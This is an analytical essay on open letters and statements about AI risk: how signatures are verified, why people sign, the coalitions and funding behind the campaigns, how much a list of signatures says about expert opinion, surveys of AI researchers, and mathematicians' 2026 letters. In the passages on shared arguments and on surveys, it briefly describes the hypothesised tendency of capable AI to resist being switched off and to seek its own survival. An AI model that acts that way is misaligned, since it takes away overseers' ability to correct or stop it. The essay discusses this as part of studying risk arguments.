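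The Future of Life Institute says it now publishes a signature only after an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of staff. It marks a signature as verified only if the institute has also been in direct contact with the person or found a public declaration by them online. For the Pro-Human AI Declaration, it asks people to use an institutional email address if they can.

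Stricter checks may explain why the counts for the Pause letter disagree. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that more than 50,000 people had signed within two months, but the Future of Life Institute's page has since shown 33,705 and, in August 2026, 31,810. Many of the 50,000 probably filled in the form but never passed the checks. It is less clear why the published total changed.

Some company employees would sign *Pacing the Frontier* only if their names stayed off the list. On launch day, the letter had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Outsiders can't check the anonymous signatures and have to trust the organisers. According to Notebookcheck, these were two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies once it was public.

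A statement can also gain authority from people who never signed it. The Pause letter cited 12 pieces of research, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts were unhappy that their work was included. One was Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, who thought the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters. Tegmark replied that citing someone only implies that they endorse the sentence in question. Citation does work that way in research, but readers of an open letter are already looking for famous supporters and may take a citation as support for the whole letter.

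### Why people signed the Pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two computer science students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did the most detailed study of why people sign an AI statement. In spring 2023 they wrote to the first hundred signatories of the Pause letter whose email addresses they could find, and to nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through online forms. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

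Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Some would have welcomed one, such as the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, who wanted to give everybody "a chance to breathe a bit". Others thought a pause was the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had really expected a pause.

Many also disagreed with the text itself. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so you sign if you agree on average.

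They signed anyway to get the attention of three groups, starting with the developers of large AI models. Several signatories sympathised with these companies, which they saw as trapped in a race that none could safely leave on its own. Reiner thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", and believed they had slowed down a little, though he admitted nobody could know. Perilli expected no such effect, because he doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build human-level AI would let a group of academics get in their way.

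Signatories who distrusted the companies put more hope in regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Perilli saw the letter as the only way to get so much attention from governments and the press. One emeritus professor was less hopeful, saying that governments understand technology only as a source of tax revenue.

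The third audience was the public, and nearly everyone Struckman and Kupiec spoke to hoped to reach it. Joe Kwon, a researcher who works on making models behave predictably, would have been happy with the publicity even if the moratorium failed. James Koppel, a software researcher, said he would do a lot to persuade one more person to take the risks seriously. Vardi disliked some lines in the letter but valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

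The signatories had very different worries. Koppel feared extinction and argued that a 1 per cent chance of it would be reason enough to stop. Most were more concerned about harms that had already begun or seemed close. "Doomsday is not upon us," said Vardi, who worried about political division and more convincing scam emails. Phillip Isola of MIT feared that countries would use AI in war, and Winfield was angry about the treatment of the low-paid workers who moderate online content. Most interviewees mentioned job losses. All the interviewees thought companies were developing AI too fast, and none would have left its development entirely to the market.

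The study is useful but weak evidence. It was written for an MIT course and was not peer-reviewed. Only about a quarter of the people contacted took part, and the researchers admit to "unabashed sampling bias". People with doubts may have been especially keen to explain themselves. MIT is over-represented because the researchers thought people there were more likely to read their emails. They also let interviewees approve how the paper presented them, which prevents misquotation but gives interviewees a chance to make their motives look better.

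The finding about the pause may also reflect when the interviews took place. Most were in late April and early May, when the companies had been ignoring the letter for a month. By then it was easy for signatories to say they had never expected the companies to stop, and some may have been more hopeful in March. The authors also tend to write "most" and "very few" rather than give numbers. Their statement that a large majority did not expect an apocalypse is partly a quotation from one anonymous respondent.

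The study also covers only early signatories, many of whom the institute had approached in person, so it provides almost no evidence about the tens of thousands who found the form online. Still, a few people like Vardi are enough to show that a signature doesn't prove agreement with the text.

### The coalition behind the Superintelligence Statement

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute mostly wanted researchers and technology executives to sign, but two years later it wanted as many kinds of people as possible. Tegmark said in CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* that earlier arguments about AI had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds", but that the criticism had now gone mainstream. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

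The institute has not explained why it recruited each group, but most of the reasons are easy to guess. It probably wanted AI scientists to show that the warning came from people who understand the technology. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell filled this role, as they had in 2023, and Hinton had won a Nobel Prize since then.

The other four Nobel laureates at the launch were there more for their prestige than for their knowledge of AI. The physicist Frank Wilczek, the astrophysicist John Mather and the economist Daron Acemoğlu won their prizes for work outside AI. The institute counted as the fourth Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 Peace Prize. Her experience is also relevant because that campaign persuaded many governments to sign a treaty banning a technology, although the governments that had it did not sign.

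Three religious signatories could reach Christians who might ignore a computer scientist. Walter Kim leads the National Association of Evangelicals, and Paolo Benanti advises the Pope on AI. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, was one of Donald Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* treated Moore's signature as further evidence of strong concern among the religious right. One signature is weak evidence for that, though it shows that the position is acceptable in those circles.

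The reason for recruiting Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck is better documented. CBS News reported that the institute was trying to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement while Trump's own staff wanted fewer limits on AI. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, so neither party could easily dismiss the cause as the other's. In its newsletter, the institute asked who would have predicted that Bannon and Rice would sign the same letter. It later added seven former members of Congress from both parties.

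Admiral Mike Mullen was the most senior US military officer under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and his signature helps to answer the objection that a ban would endanger national security. The entrepreneurs Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson made fortunes in business, which makes it harder to call the signatories anti-business. The musician will.i.am uses AI in his own work, so he is not against the technology in general.

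The actors and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex brought publicity. Bloomberg, Engadget and Transformer all put Harry or Meghan in their headlines, although Hardin's press release describes the couple as "digital safety advocates" and leaves them out of the list of names under its headline.

These people gave various reasons for signing. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, wrote about human rights and justice. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whose wife once sat on OpenAI's board, complained about AI that would "groom our kids" and make money from advertising. Few of the signatories quoted in the press release mentioned extinction. Several argued that people can have useful AI tools without superintelligence, which Moore and Harari both called "completely unnecessary". The institute makes the same argument in its introduction to the statement, so the signatories may have picked it up there.

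The heads of the big American AI companies had turned down Tegmark's invitation, which he told CBS News he had expected. He sympathised with them because they were stuck in a race, and said the aim was to stigmatise that race until the US government stepped in. Altman's signature would have been welcome, but a refusal also suited a campaign aimed at his industry. Musk, the most prominent signatory of the Pause letter, did not sign this time. CBS News pointed out that he had been quietly founding his own AI company while calling for the pause.

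By the end of October, the institute counted researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories. Serving American officials are harder to find. The American officials named in the press release had all left office, which made it easier for them to sign, but none of them could carry out the prohibition.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The institute's next project was aimed at organisations. In January 2026 about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, including church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressive organisers and Trump supporters. Tegmark had sent the invitations after a smaller trial meeting in Manhattan, and Nguyen reported that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked in.

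The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that companies tended to dominate such events because of their size and money. The exclusion was a big change from 2017, when Altman and Musk endorsed principles that came out of one of the institute's conferences.

Every principle in the final text had the support of at least 94 per cent of the guests. The institute had made agreement more likely by choosing the guests, keeping out the people most likely to object and writing the preamble itself, but Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme *War Room*, was still surprised by how quickly they agreed. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, wrote that members of the coalition had drafted the text at several workshops and gathered in New Orleans to ratify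 it. Weingarten helped draft the text but missed the meeting.

The organisations that endorsed the result on 4 March included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the parents' group Parents RISE!, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Over a hundred individuals also signed, and many more have signed since. The industry was not permanently excluded. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run Microsoft's AI division, signed later.

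An organisation has staff, money and members, and unlike most individual signatories, it can keep lobbying after the launch. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union might have pushed for child safety on its own, but could put only limited pressure on lawmakers. She said lawmakers would get nervous if it worked with other unions, religious groups and some political opponents, and she described the declaration as a way to keep these groups' efforts coordinated.

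Organisations also have more reason than individuals to read the text carefully, because their leaders answer to members. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation, published a supplement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. In it, the institute supports "the spirit" of the principles and affirms the five general headings rather than each of the 33 principles. It also adds eight demands, such as stronger labour rights and protection for copyright, and warns against treating AI adoption as inevitable.

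An organisation's endorsement is still easy to misread. The Verge first reported, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, that the AFL-CIO had signed. It later corrected this to the Tech Institute, a separate body. In other cases, leaders may have signed without asking their members, who could well disagree.

The declaration's length causes another difficulty. One of its 33 principles repeats the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, with the same two conditions, while others cover chatbots that encourage suicide, personal data and company monopolies. A parents' group that joined to protect children has therefore also endorsed the prohibition. In the draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* for the New Orleans meeting, the signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, a phrase that does not appear in the final text.

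Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing". That is true of some of the principles, but the newspaper added that the new allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears, and a union worried about jobs may lose interest once it wins protection for its members.

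### Who pays for the campaigns

Allen told the guests in New Orleans that nobody could engineer a pro-human movement with money or media, only inspire one. Even so, in February 2026 the institute began an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. All five states were due to elect a senator that November, which is probably partly why the institute chose them. As a charity, the institute can't support candidates, but it can make AI an issue that they have to talk about.

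In autumn 2025 the institute also offered more than $100,000 in prizes for videos and other digital media that spread its ideas about keeping AI under human control. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that AI safety groups were backing videos by online influencers.

Musk's money attracted the most suspicion in 2023. Reuters first called the Musk Foundation the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to a major donor. Some people suspected that Musk wanted to slow down OpenAI. Tegmark found this "hilarious" and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. The suspicion was reasonable in Musk's case, since a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have given a new company six months to catch up without holding it back. It is less convincing as an explanation of the institute's motives, since the institute had been warning about advanced AI for years.

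The institute doesn't depend on Musk for money either. Its largest known gift, tokens worth about $665 million, came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The Center for AI Safety has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Both organisers therefore rely heavily on fortunes made in technology, although they campaign against some of the industry's plans.

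Some of this money also reaches the press. Transformer, which covers AI policy, disclosed in its story on the Superintelligence Statement that the institute is a donor to its publisher. The story presented the signatories and the poll as evidence of a growing coalition. The only opposing views it quoted came from White House officials who had dismissed AI risk before the statement came out.

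## What a list of signatures shows about expert opinion

Suppose 20,000 people work in a field and 500 of them sign a public warning. If half the field shares the worry, the warning's organiser needed signatures from only one in twenty of 10,000 possible supporters. If a tenth of the field shares it, the organiser needed one in four of 2,000. A hard-working organiser could manage either, so a reader can't tell from the list which is true. The list shows only that at least 2.5 per cent of the field (500 of 20,000) shares the worry.

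The number of signatures on a statement is too high even as a minimum count of the experts who agree with it if some signatories, like Bruce Schneier, don't believe its main claim. A longer list raises that minimum, but it may be longer only because the organiser had more staff or an easier web form.

Organisers could make their lists more informative by saying how many people they invited and how many declined, but they seldom do. One exception is Max Tegmark's disclosure that every head of a leading American AI company had turned him down, which gives a complete count for that small group.

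A list of signatures gives only a minimum number of experts who hold a view, but that is enough to refute the claim that no serious researcher holds it. In 2023 many people thought of extinction by AI as science fiction, and the Center for AI Safety could answer them by pointing to signatories who had written standard textbooks on artificial intelligence, deep learning and reinforcement learning. In its press release, the center went further and described the signatories as "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, but the signatures could show only that some eminent people thought so. The center did mention in the release that Meta's leaders had not signed, whereas most organisers say less about who is missing from their lists.

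### Two lists about other sciences

The Oregon Petition is a well-known example of a long list that gave a false picture of a field. In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organization, began collecting signatures from Americans who rejected the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and saw no convincing evidence that these gases would cause catastrophic warming. More than 31,000 people signed, including about 9,000 with doctorates.

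The total is less impressive given how many people could sign. The organisers accepted anybody with a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject, including engineering and medicine. Roughly ten million Americans had earned such a degree since the early 1970s, so the signatories made up about 0.3 per cent of them. The organisers listed 39 of the signatories as climatologists. Meanwhile, surveys of climate scientists repeatedly found that large majorities believed people were warming the planet.

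Project Steve, a parody from the debate over evolution, makes the same point. Creationists and supporters of intelligent design had been publishing lists of scientists who doubted Darwin. In 2003 the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution in American schools, replied with a list of scientists who accepted evolution and were named Steve or a variant such as Stephanie or Esteban. The choice of name honours the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. The list had 220 signatories at its launch and now has more than 1,400.

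About 1 per cent of Americans have a name like Steve, so each Steve who signs represents roughly a hundred scientists, and the 220 at the launch represent about 22,000. The method works because people's names have nothing to do with their views on evolution. It doesn't show how many Steves refused to sign, so the estimate is still a minimum, but it is a hundred times the number of signatures. Readers can also apply the test to a rival list by counting its Steves.

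### When a second opinion adds evidence

The number of experts who are worried doesn't show how they came to be worried. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considered a layperson who hears two experts disagree and can't follow the technical argument. He listed five things that might help: the experts' performance in debate, the number of other experts on each side, credentials, interests and biases, and past record. A short public statement provides mainly numbers and credentials, so readers have to find the rest themselves.

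Goldman doubted that the number of people who agree is strong evidence on its own. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more from the opinions of a thousand followers. Likewise, a fourth person repeating a rumour doesn't make it more likely to be true if all four heard it from the same source.

He set this out with probabilities. Call the disputed claim H and the first expert X. X's belief supports H to the extent that X is more likely to believe H if it is true than if it is false. The measure of this is a likelihood ratio, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

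P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

To take invented numbers, suppose X has a 60 per cent chance of believing the claim if it is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. X is therefore three times as likely to believe the claim if it is true. A reader who gave the claim a 50 per cent chance before learning that X believes it should now give it odds of three to one, or 75 per cent.

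Now a second expert, Y, agrees with X. The reader should multiply the odds by a second ratio, which takes X's belief as given:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y investigated separately and is as reliable as X, this ratio is also 3, and the odds rise to nine to one, or 90 per cent. If Y copies everything X believes, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the reader stays at 75 per cent. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only 80 per cent of the time but is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

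Y's agreement with X is still evidence if Y is only partly independent of X. If Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time when X is right and 60 per cent of the time when X is wrong, a reader who was 75 per cent confident that X is right can become 80 per cent confident after Y agrees. Goldman described two ways Y might become independent enough. Y can gather separate evidence, for instance by running a different experiment. Y can also listen to X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them.

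A smaller group can be better evidence than a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. Goldman wrote that he would not side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thought creationists relied more on their opinion leaders.

### Signing after Hinton and Bengio

The philosopher David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* (2007) that Goldman had been too hard on followers. According to Alves and Posselt's account of his argument in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, people who rely on a weather forecaster may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. If sensible people who know her record all trust her, a stranger has more reason to trust her.

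Someone who knows nothing about a subject can still provide evidence about it by tending to follow good judges. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50 per cent chance of being true and thinks X is equally likely to be a good judge or a useless one. A good judge believes the claim 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent if it is false, while a useless one believes it half the time either way. Learning that X believes the claim raises the reader's estimate to 65 per cent. Y knows nothing about the subject but follows good judges 90 per cent of the time and useless ones 30 per cent. If Y follows X, the reader's estimate can rise to about 73 per cent.

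This is consistent with Goldman's formula. From the reader's point of view, Y is more likely to agree when the claim is true, because X is then more likely to be a good judge, so the second ratio is greater than 1. Coady is right that followers often pass Goldman's test, but the evidence they can add is limited. In this example, even a million careful followers could only convince the reader that X is a good judge, and a good judge's opinion alone justifies 80 per cent confidence in the claim.

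Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are usually the early signatories who attract others to AI statements. A computer scientist who signs because she trusts Hinton is vouching for him, as in Coady's example. But Hinton has a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, so readers need little more evidence that he is a good scientist. They are less sure whether he can predict what machines more capable than people would do, and his colleagues have no record of such predictions to judge him by. The computer scientist's signature is stronger evidence if she spent a month looking for mistakes in his reasoning and found none.

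Some later signatures add no evidence that a statement is right. Ricardo Baeza-Yates signed the Pause letter although he disagreed with its reasons, and readers of the list can't tell him from a colleague who checked those reasons and agreed.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett suggests a test that outsiders can sometimes use, which is to ask how confidently one could have predicted the second of two opinions after hearing the first. If the agreement was certain in advance, the two opinions count as one. By this test, readers learn little when the staff of an organisation that exists to reduce AI risk sign a warning about it, and much more when a known sceptic signs.

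People's opinions can be dependent even if nobody copies anyone else. In Barnett's example, millions of people determine the sex of a chicken from the way it walks, and one woman does so from the way it moves its head. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. The millions say that a certain chicken is male, and the woman says it is female. Barnett thinks a bystander should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions all use the same method.

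Signatories of AI statements may rely on the same argument. Many people who fear extinction argue that a capable system with almost any goal would resist being switched off, because it could not then achieve the goal. If that argument has a flaw that everybody misses, a thousand people who accept it have all made the same mistake. Each competent person who checks the argument and finds no flaw makes a flaw a little less likely, but the thousandth check adds much less evidence than the tenth.

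According to *Value of independence between experts*, independence also helps because groups with a wider range of perspectives can challenge a hypothesis in more ways and so make fewer mistakes. A public statement gains little from this if its signatories receive the finished text separately and never discuss it together.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers can find out what people in a field think by surveying them. AI Impacts, a research organisation led by Katja Grace, invited about 20,000 people who had presented or published work at major AI venues to take a survey, and 2,778 replied. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was about 16 per cent.

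A minority of very high answers raised the mean above the median. If five people answer 0, 1, 5, 14 and 60 per cent, their median is also 5 per cent, but their mean is 16. The median is a better guide to the typical respondent, who neither dismissed the danger nor expected it to happen.

Six out of seven people invited to take the survey didn't reply, so it too may not represent the whole group. Half the respondents gave a probability of at least 5 per cent. If everyone else would have given a lower one, the share of all 20,000 giving at least 5 per cent would be 7 per cent or less. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the result could depend on why people didn't reply. Unlike most organisers of statements, though, AI Impacts did report how many people it had invited.

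Two people who didn't reply to the AI Impacts survey explained why in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took extinction too seriously from the start. If other sceptics did the same, the results overstate how worried researchers are. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face said she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She guessed junior researchers were more likely to respond, which might distort the results in either direction. She also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences.

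Dietterich's objection to the framing has some merit. Some of the questions told respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task. A person who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of such a machine, and a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it exists, puts the overall risk at 5 per cent. Readers who see the 10 per cent without the assumption will think this person's estimate of the overall risk is twice as high as it is.

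He also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, which is probably the best reason not to treat 5 per cent as a measurement of the risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from the effective altruism movement, which has funded campaigns on the same risk. Grace replied that people ought to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern, and that she had written a detailed piece on the arguments against it. Her defence is reasonable if one reads the survey as evidence of what researchers believe, not of how likely extinction is.

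A smaller survey helps explain how so many people can endorse a warning while disagreeing about the danger. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning and got 111 replies. About 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent also agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These figures add up to 121 per cent, so at least about a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements.

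A person can think both that a danger deserves attention and that the people who talk about it most exaggerate it. Such a person might well sign the extinction statement, and a reader of the list would assume that they expect extinction.

Field's sample has weaknesses. Only a tenth of the people he emailed replied, and he recruited most of the AI safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship he was on. But these researchers made up only about 9 per cent of respondents, and the main result doesn't depend on them. Asked whether researchers should be concerned, academics averaged 3.95 and people in industry 3.71 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

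The respondents who worried least also knew least about the theory of AI safety. Overall, 63 per cent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek certain things, such as their own survival. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain such concepts better. That might change some minds, but the causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

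Researchers' opinions may have changed a good deal since these two surveys. AI Impacts collected its answers in 2023, and Field published his results before AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics in 2026.

### Whose expertise counts

Field's safety researchers knew less than his other respondents about some ordinary machine-learning methods, but more about safety theory. It is not obvious which group has more expertise on extinction. *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, is about people who are competent in one field and pass judgment in another where they are not. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a great chemist who signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Pauling later insisted that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, but medical researchers found otherwise.

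Ballantyne leaves room for experts to speak outside their own field. He points out that many important questions need evidence and skills from several fields, so nobody can answer them without trespassing. How likely AI is to cause human extinction is one such question. A computer scientist may know how capable the next systems will be, but not how easily a terrorist could grow a virus or how quickly governments would respond. It therefore helps to ask which part of a statement each signatory is qualified to judge. A list with specialists on every part is better evidence than one with only machine-learning researchers, even a thousand of them, provided that each specialist considered the part they know about.

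Some claims in a statement may fall outside science. Fileva warns in *What Do Experts Know?* that positions presented as expert opinion often include values from outside the expert's field. Anyone who signs the sentence that AI risk "should be a global priority" is also judging how governments should divide their attention and money, and Hinton's knowledge of neural networks gives him no special authority on that.

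### Mathematicians on mathematics and on civilisation

Two groups of mathematicians published statements within a week of each other in September 2026. One group wrote about what AI companies were doing to mathematics, which its members had worked on all their lives, and the other wrote about the future of humanity.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. According to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, the medallists argued that the purpose of mathematics was "conceptual understanding and insight", and that the "mass production" of proofs by AI was endangering the human culture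 behind the discipline.

*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes their reasoning in more detail. The medallists accepted that AI could now solve important open problems. They argued that such problems had served as landmarks because solving one usually required a new idea, which other mathematicians then simplified over many years until students could learn it. A company that treats the problems as a test for its models has no reason to do this work. The medallists complained that companies had rushed to announce some solutions before anybody had written them up properly, extracted the new ideas or credited earlier research. They also worried about students, who learn to do research by struggling with problems.

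Few people are better qualified to make most of these claims. The medallists have seen how mathematical ideas spread, and they have trained students. Fewer than seventy people have ever won the medal and probably fewer than fifty are alive, so the 25 are about half of the living winners or slightly more, which is too large a share to be an eccentric fringe of top mathematicians. But they discussed the text for only a week, and published it without consulting more widely because they thought the matter urgent.

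Expertise doesn't settle every part of their case either. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that mathematicians had changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, for example when they accepted computer-assisted proofs, and would do so again. His employer has an interest in this conclusion, just as the medallists have an interest in the status of human mathematicians, but his argument is a fair one about a future neither side has seen. Another Fields medallist, Timothy Gowers, published an explanation of why he had not signed, which is useful because most people who decline to sign a statement do so silently.

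Terence Tao (2026), one of the 25, invited other people to add their names, and more than 7,000 did within a week. Their signatures are weaker evidence of expert opinion than the first 25, because nobody knows how many mathematicians saw the invitation and ignored it. The medallists went beyond their subject in places, describing the trouble in mathematics as part of wider problems affecting other professions "as well as the whole of society".

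The second group, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, went much further. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, sent to the Society's president on 16 September, expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and what it meant for "humanity and civilisation". Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reports that they wanted the Society to declare an emergency. Kovalenko (2026), in *Математики говорять про надзвичайну загрозу від ШІ*, adds that they asked it to use its authority to put this view to the government and the media. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day. The Society seems to have responded with a conference, and Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, wondered whether this was what the signatories wanted.

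Their case rests on what they had seen in their own work. Ben Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, wrote that people often dismiss warnings about AI as company hype, but that mathematicians could see "independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development was worrying. He is right about the speed, because mathematicians know how hard the problems AI has solved were and didn't need Hinton or an AI company to tell them. In Goldman's terms, their belief that AI is advancing quickly has its own route to the truth, so it adds evidence.

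The inference from rapid progress to danger is harder. A machine that can prove difficult theorems may or may not be able to run a company or design a weapon, and if it can, people may or may not keep control of it. Mathematicians have no more experience with these questions than many other clever people. Their letter should therefore make a reader more confident that AI is improving very fast, but only slightly more confident that it threatens civilisation. Ballantyne would probably count the second claim as trespassing, though the signatories sensibly asked a national academy with experts in many fields to consider the question.

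### What a signature costs

A signature is better evidence of a person's beliefs if somebody who didn't mean it would have a lot to lose by signing. Suppose 30 per cent of the people who believe a popular statement sign it, and 15 per cent of those who don't believe it also sign. Each signature then only doubles the odds that the signatory is sincere. If signing a different statement might end a career, perhaps 4 per cent of believers and 0.2 per cent of the others would sign, and each signature would multiply the odds by twenty. The second list would be much shorter, but a reader could be more confident that the people on it meant what they signed.

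Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is suspicious of trusting experts because they would not take such a risk if they were wrong. To a writer who had noted how widespread this reasoning is, he replies that thinking in stereotypes is widespread too. He is right that a sacrifice can't show that a belief is true, since people have ruined themselves for mistaken causes, though it can reduce the likelihood that someone is saying something merely because it is convenient.

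People inside AI companies can give the strongest signals of sincerity, because they have salaries, shares and colleagues to lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares without such a promise. People who sign a statement rarely risk nearly as much, and employees who signed the Pacing letter with their companies' approval probably risked very little.

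Insiders may also profit from a warning. A company can benefit if investors decide its technology is powerful enough to be dangerous, or if new rules are too expensive for smaller competitors. Goldman thought readers should trust an expert less if they had good evidence of such an interest and no evidence of a similar interest on the other side. He cited a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies paid for by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those paid for by drug companies.

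That rule is hard to apply to AI executives because a warning may advertise their product but may also lead to regulation they would rather avoid. Safety researchers have a simpler interest, since their funding depends on donors and governments that take the risk seriously. Goldman warned that a whole field may exaggerate its findings to attract money, and that outsiders will have trouble noticing. The same suspicion applies to AI researchers who dismiss the risk, because strict rules could shrink their field.

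The mathematicians who wrote to Nurse tried to remove this suspicion. "None of us have any significant involvement with AI companies," they wrote, so readers can discount the possibility that they were promoting a product. But established scientists risk almost nothing by signing such a letter, so their signatures don't show how strongly they hold its views. The rule against involvement with AI companies also kept out some of the mathematicians who knew the technology best. Tao supported the letter and is a Fellow, but he was not eligible to sign because he had worked with AI companies.

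Tao's signature on the medallists' declaration may be more informative. He had been publicly optimistic about AI in mathematics for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. By signing, he criticised companies he had worked with and drew attention to his own change of mind. His signature also passes Barnett's test better than a lifelong critic's would, since few people could have predicted it a year before.

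## Whether statements change public opinion

People may hear of a public statement on AI risk, agree with it, change their minds because of it, or come to rank AI higher among the issues they care about, which researchers call an increase in salience. One of these effects can occur without the next. For example, someone who already worries about AI can read the extinction statement and agree with it without changing their mind, and someone who does change their mind may still care more about other issues, such as rent.

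Most of the evidence concerns whether people agree with a statement, which is relatively easy to measure. Pollsters show people the text and ask what they think of it. Many respondents will be reading it for the first time, so their answers measure how acceptable they find the statement, not how much it has influenced public opinion.

### Agreement with the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities, an American think tank, polled 2,407 adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, a few days after the extinction statement came out. It estimated that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement, 26 per cent disagreed and 12 per cent were neutral. When it asked whether people "supported" the statement, the estimate was 58 per cent. The respondents came from an online panel, and the researchers adjusted the results to match the adult population by age, sex, race, income, education, party and state.

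Most of these people did not expect AI to kill everyone. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 15 per cent, and the most common answer was about 1 per cent. In their daily lives, about two-thirds worried about AI only a little or not at all. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with the sentence might not support particular policies for acting on it.

Other groups have responded differently to the same sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70 per cent of American voters agreed with it, and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates in which about 40 per cent did. The students' answers are consistent with the Rethink Priorities poll, in which adults under 25 were the most likely to disagree.

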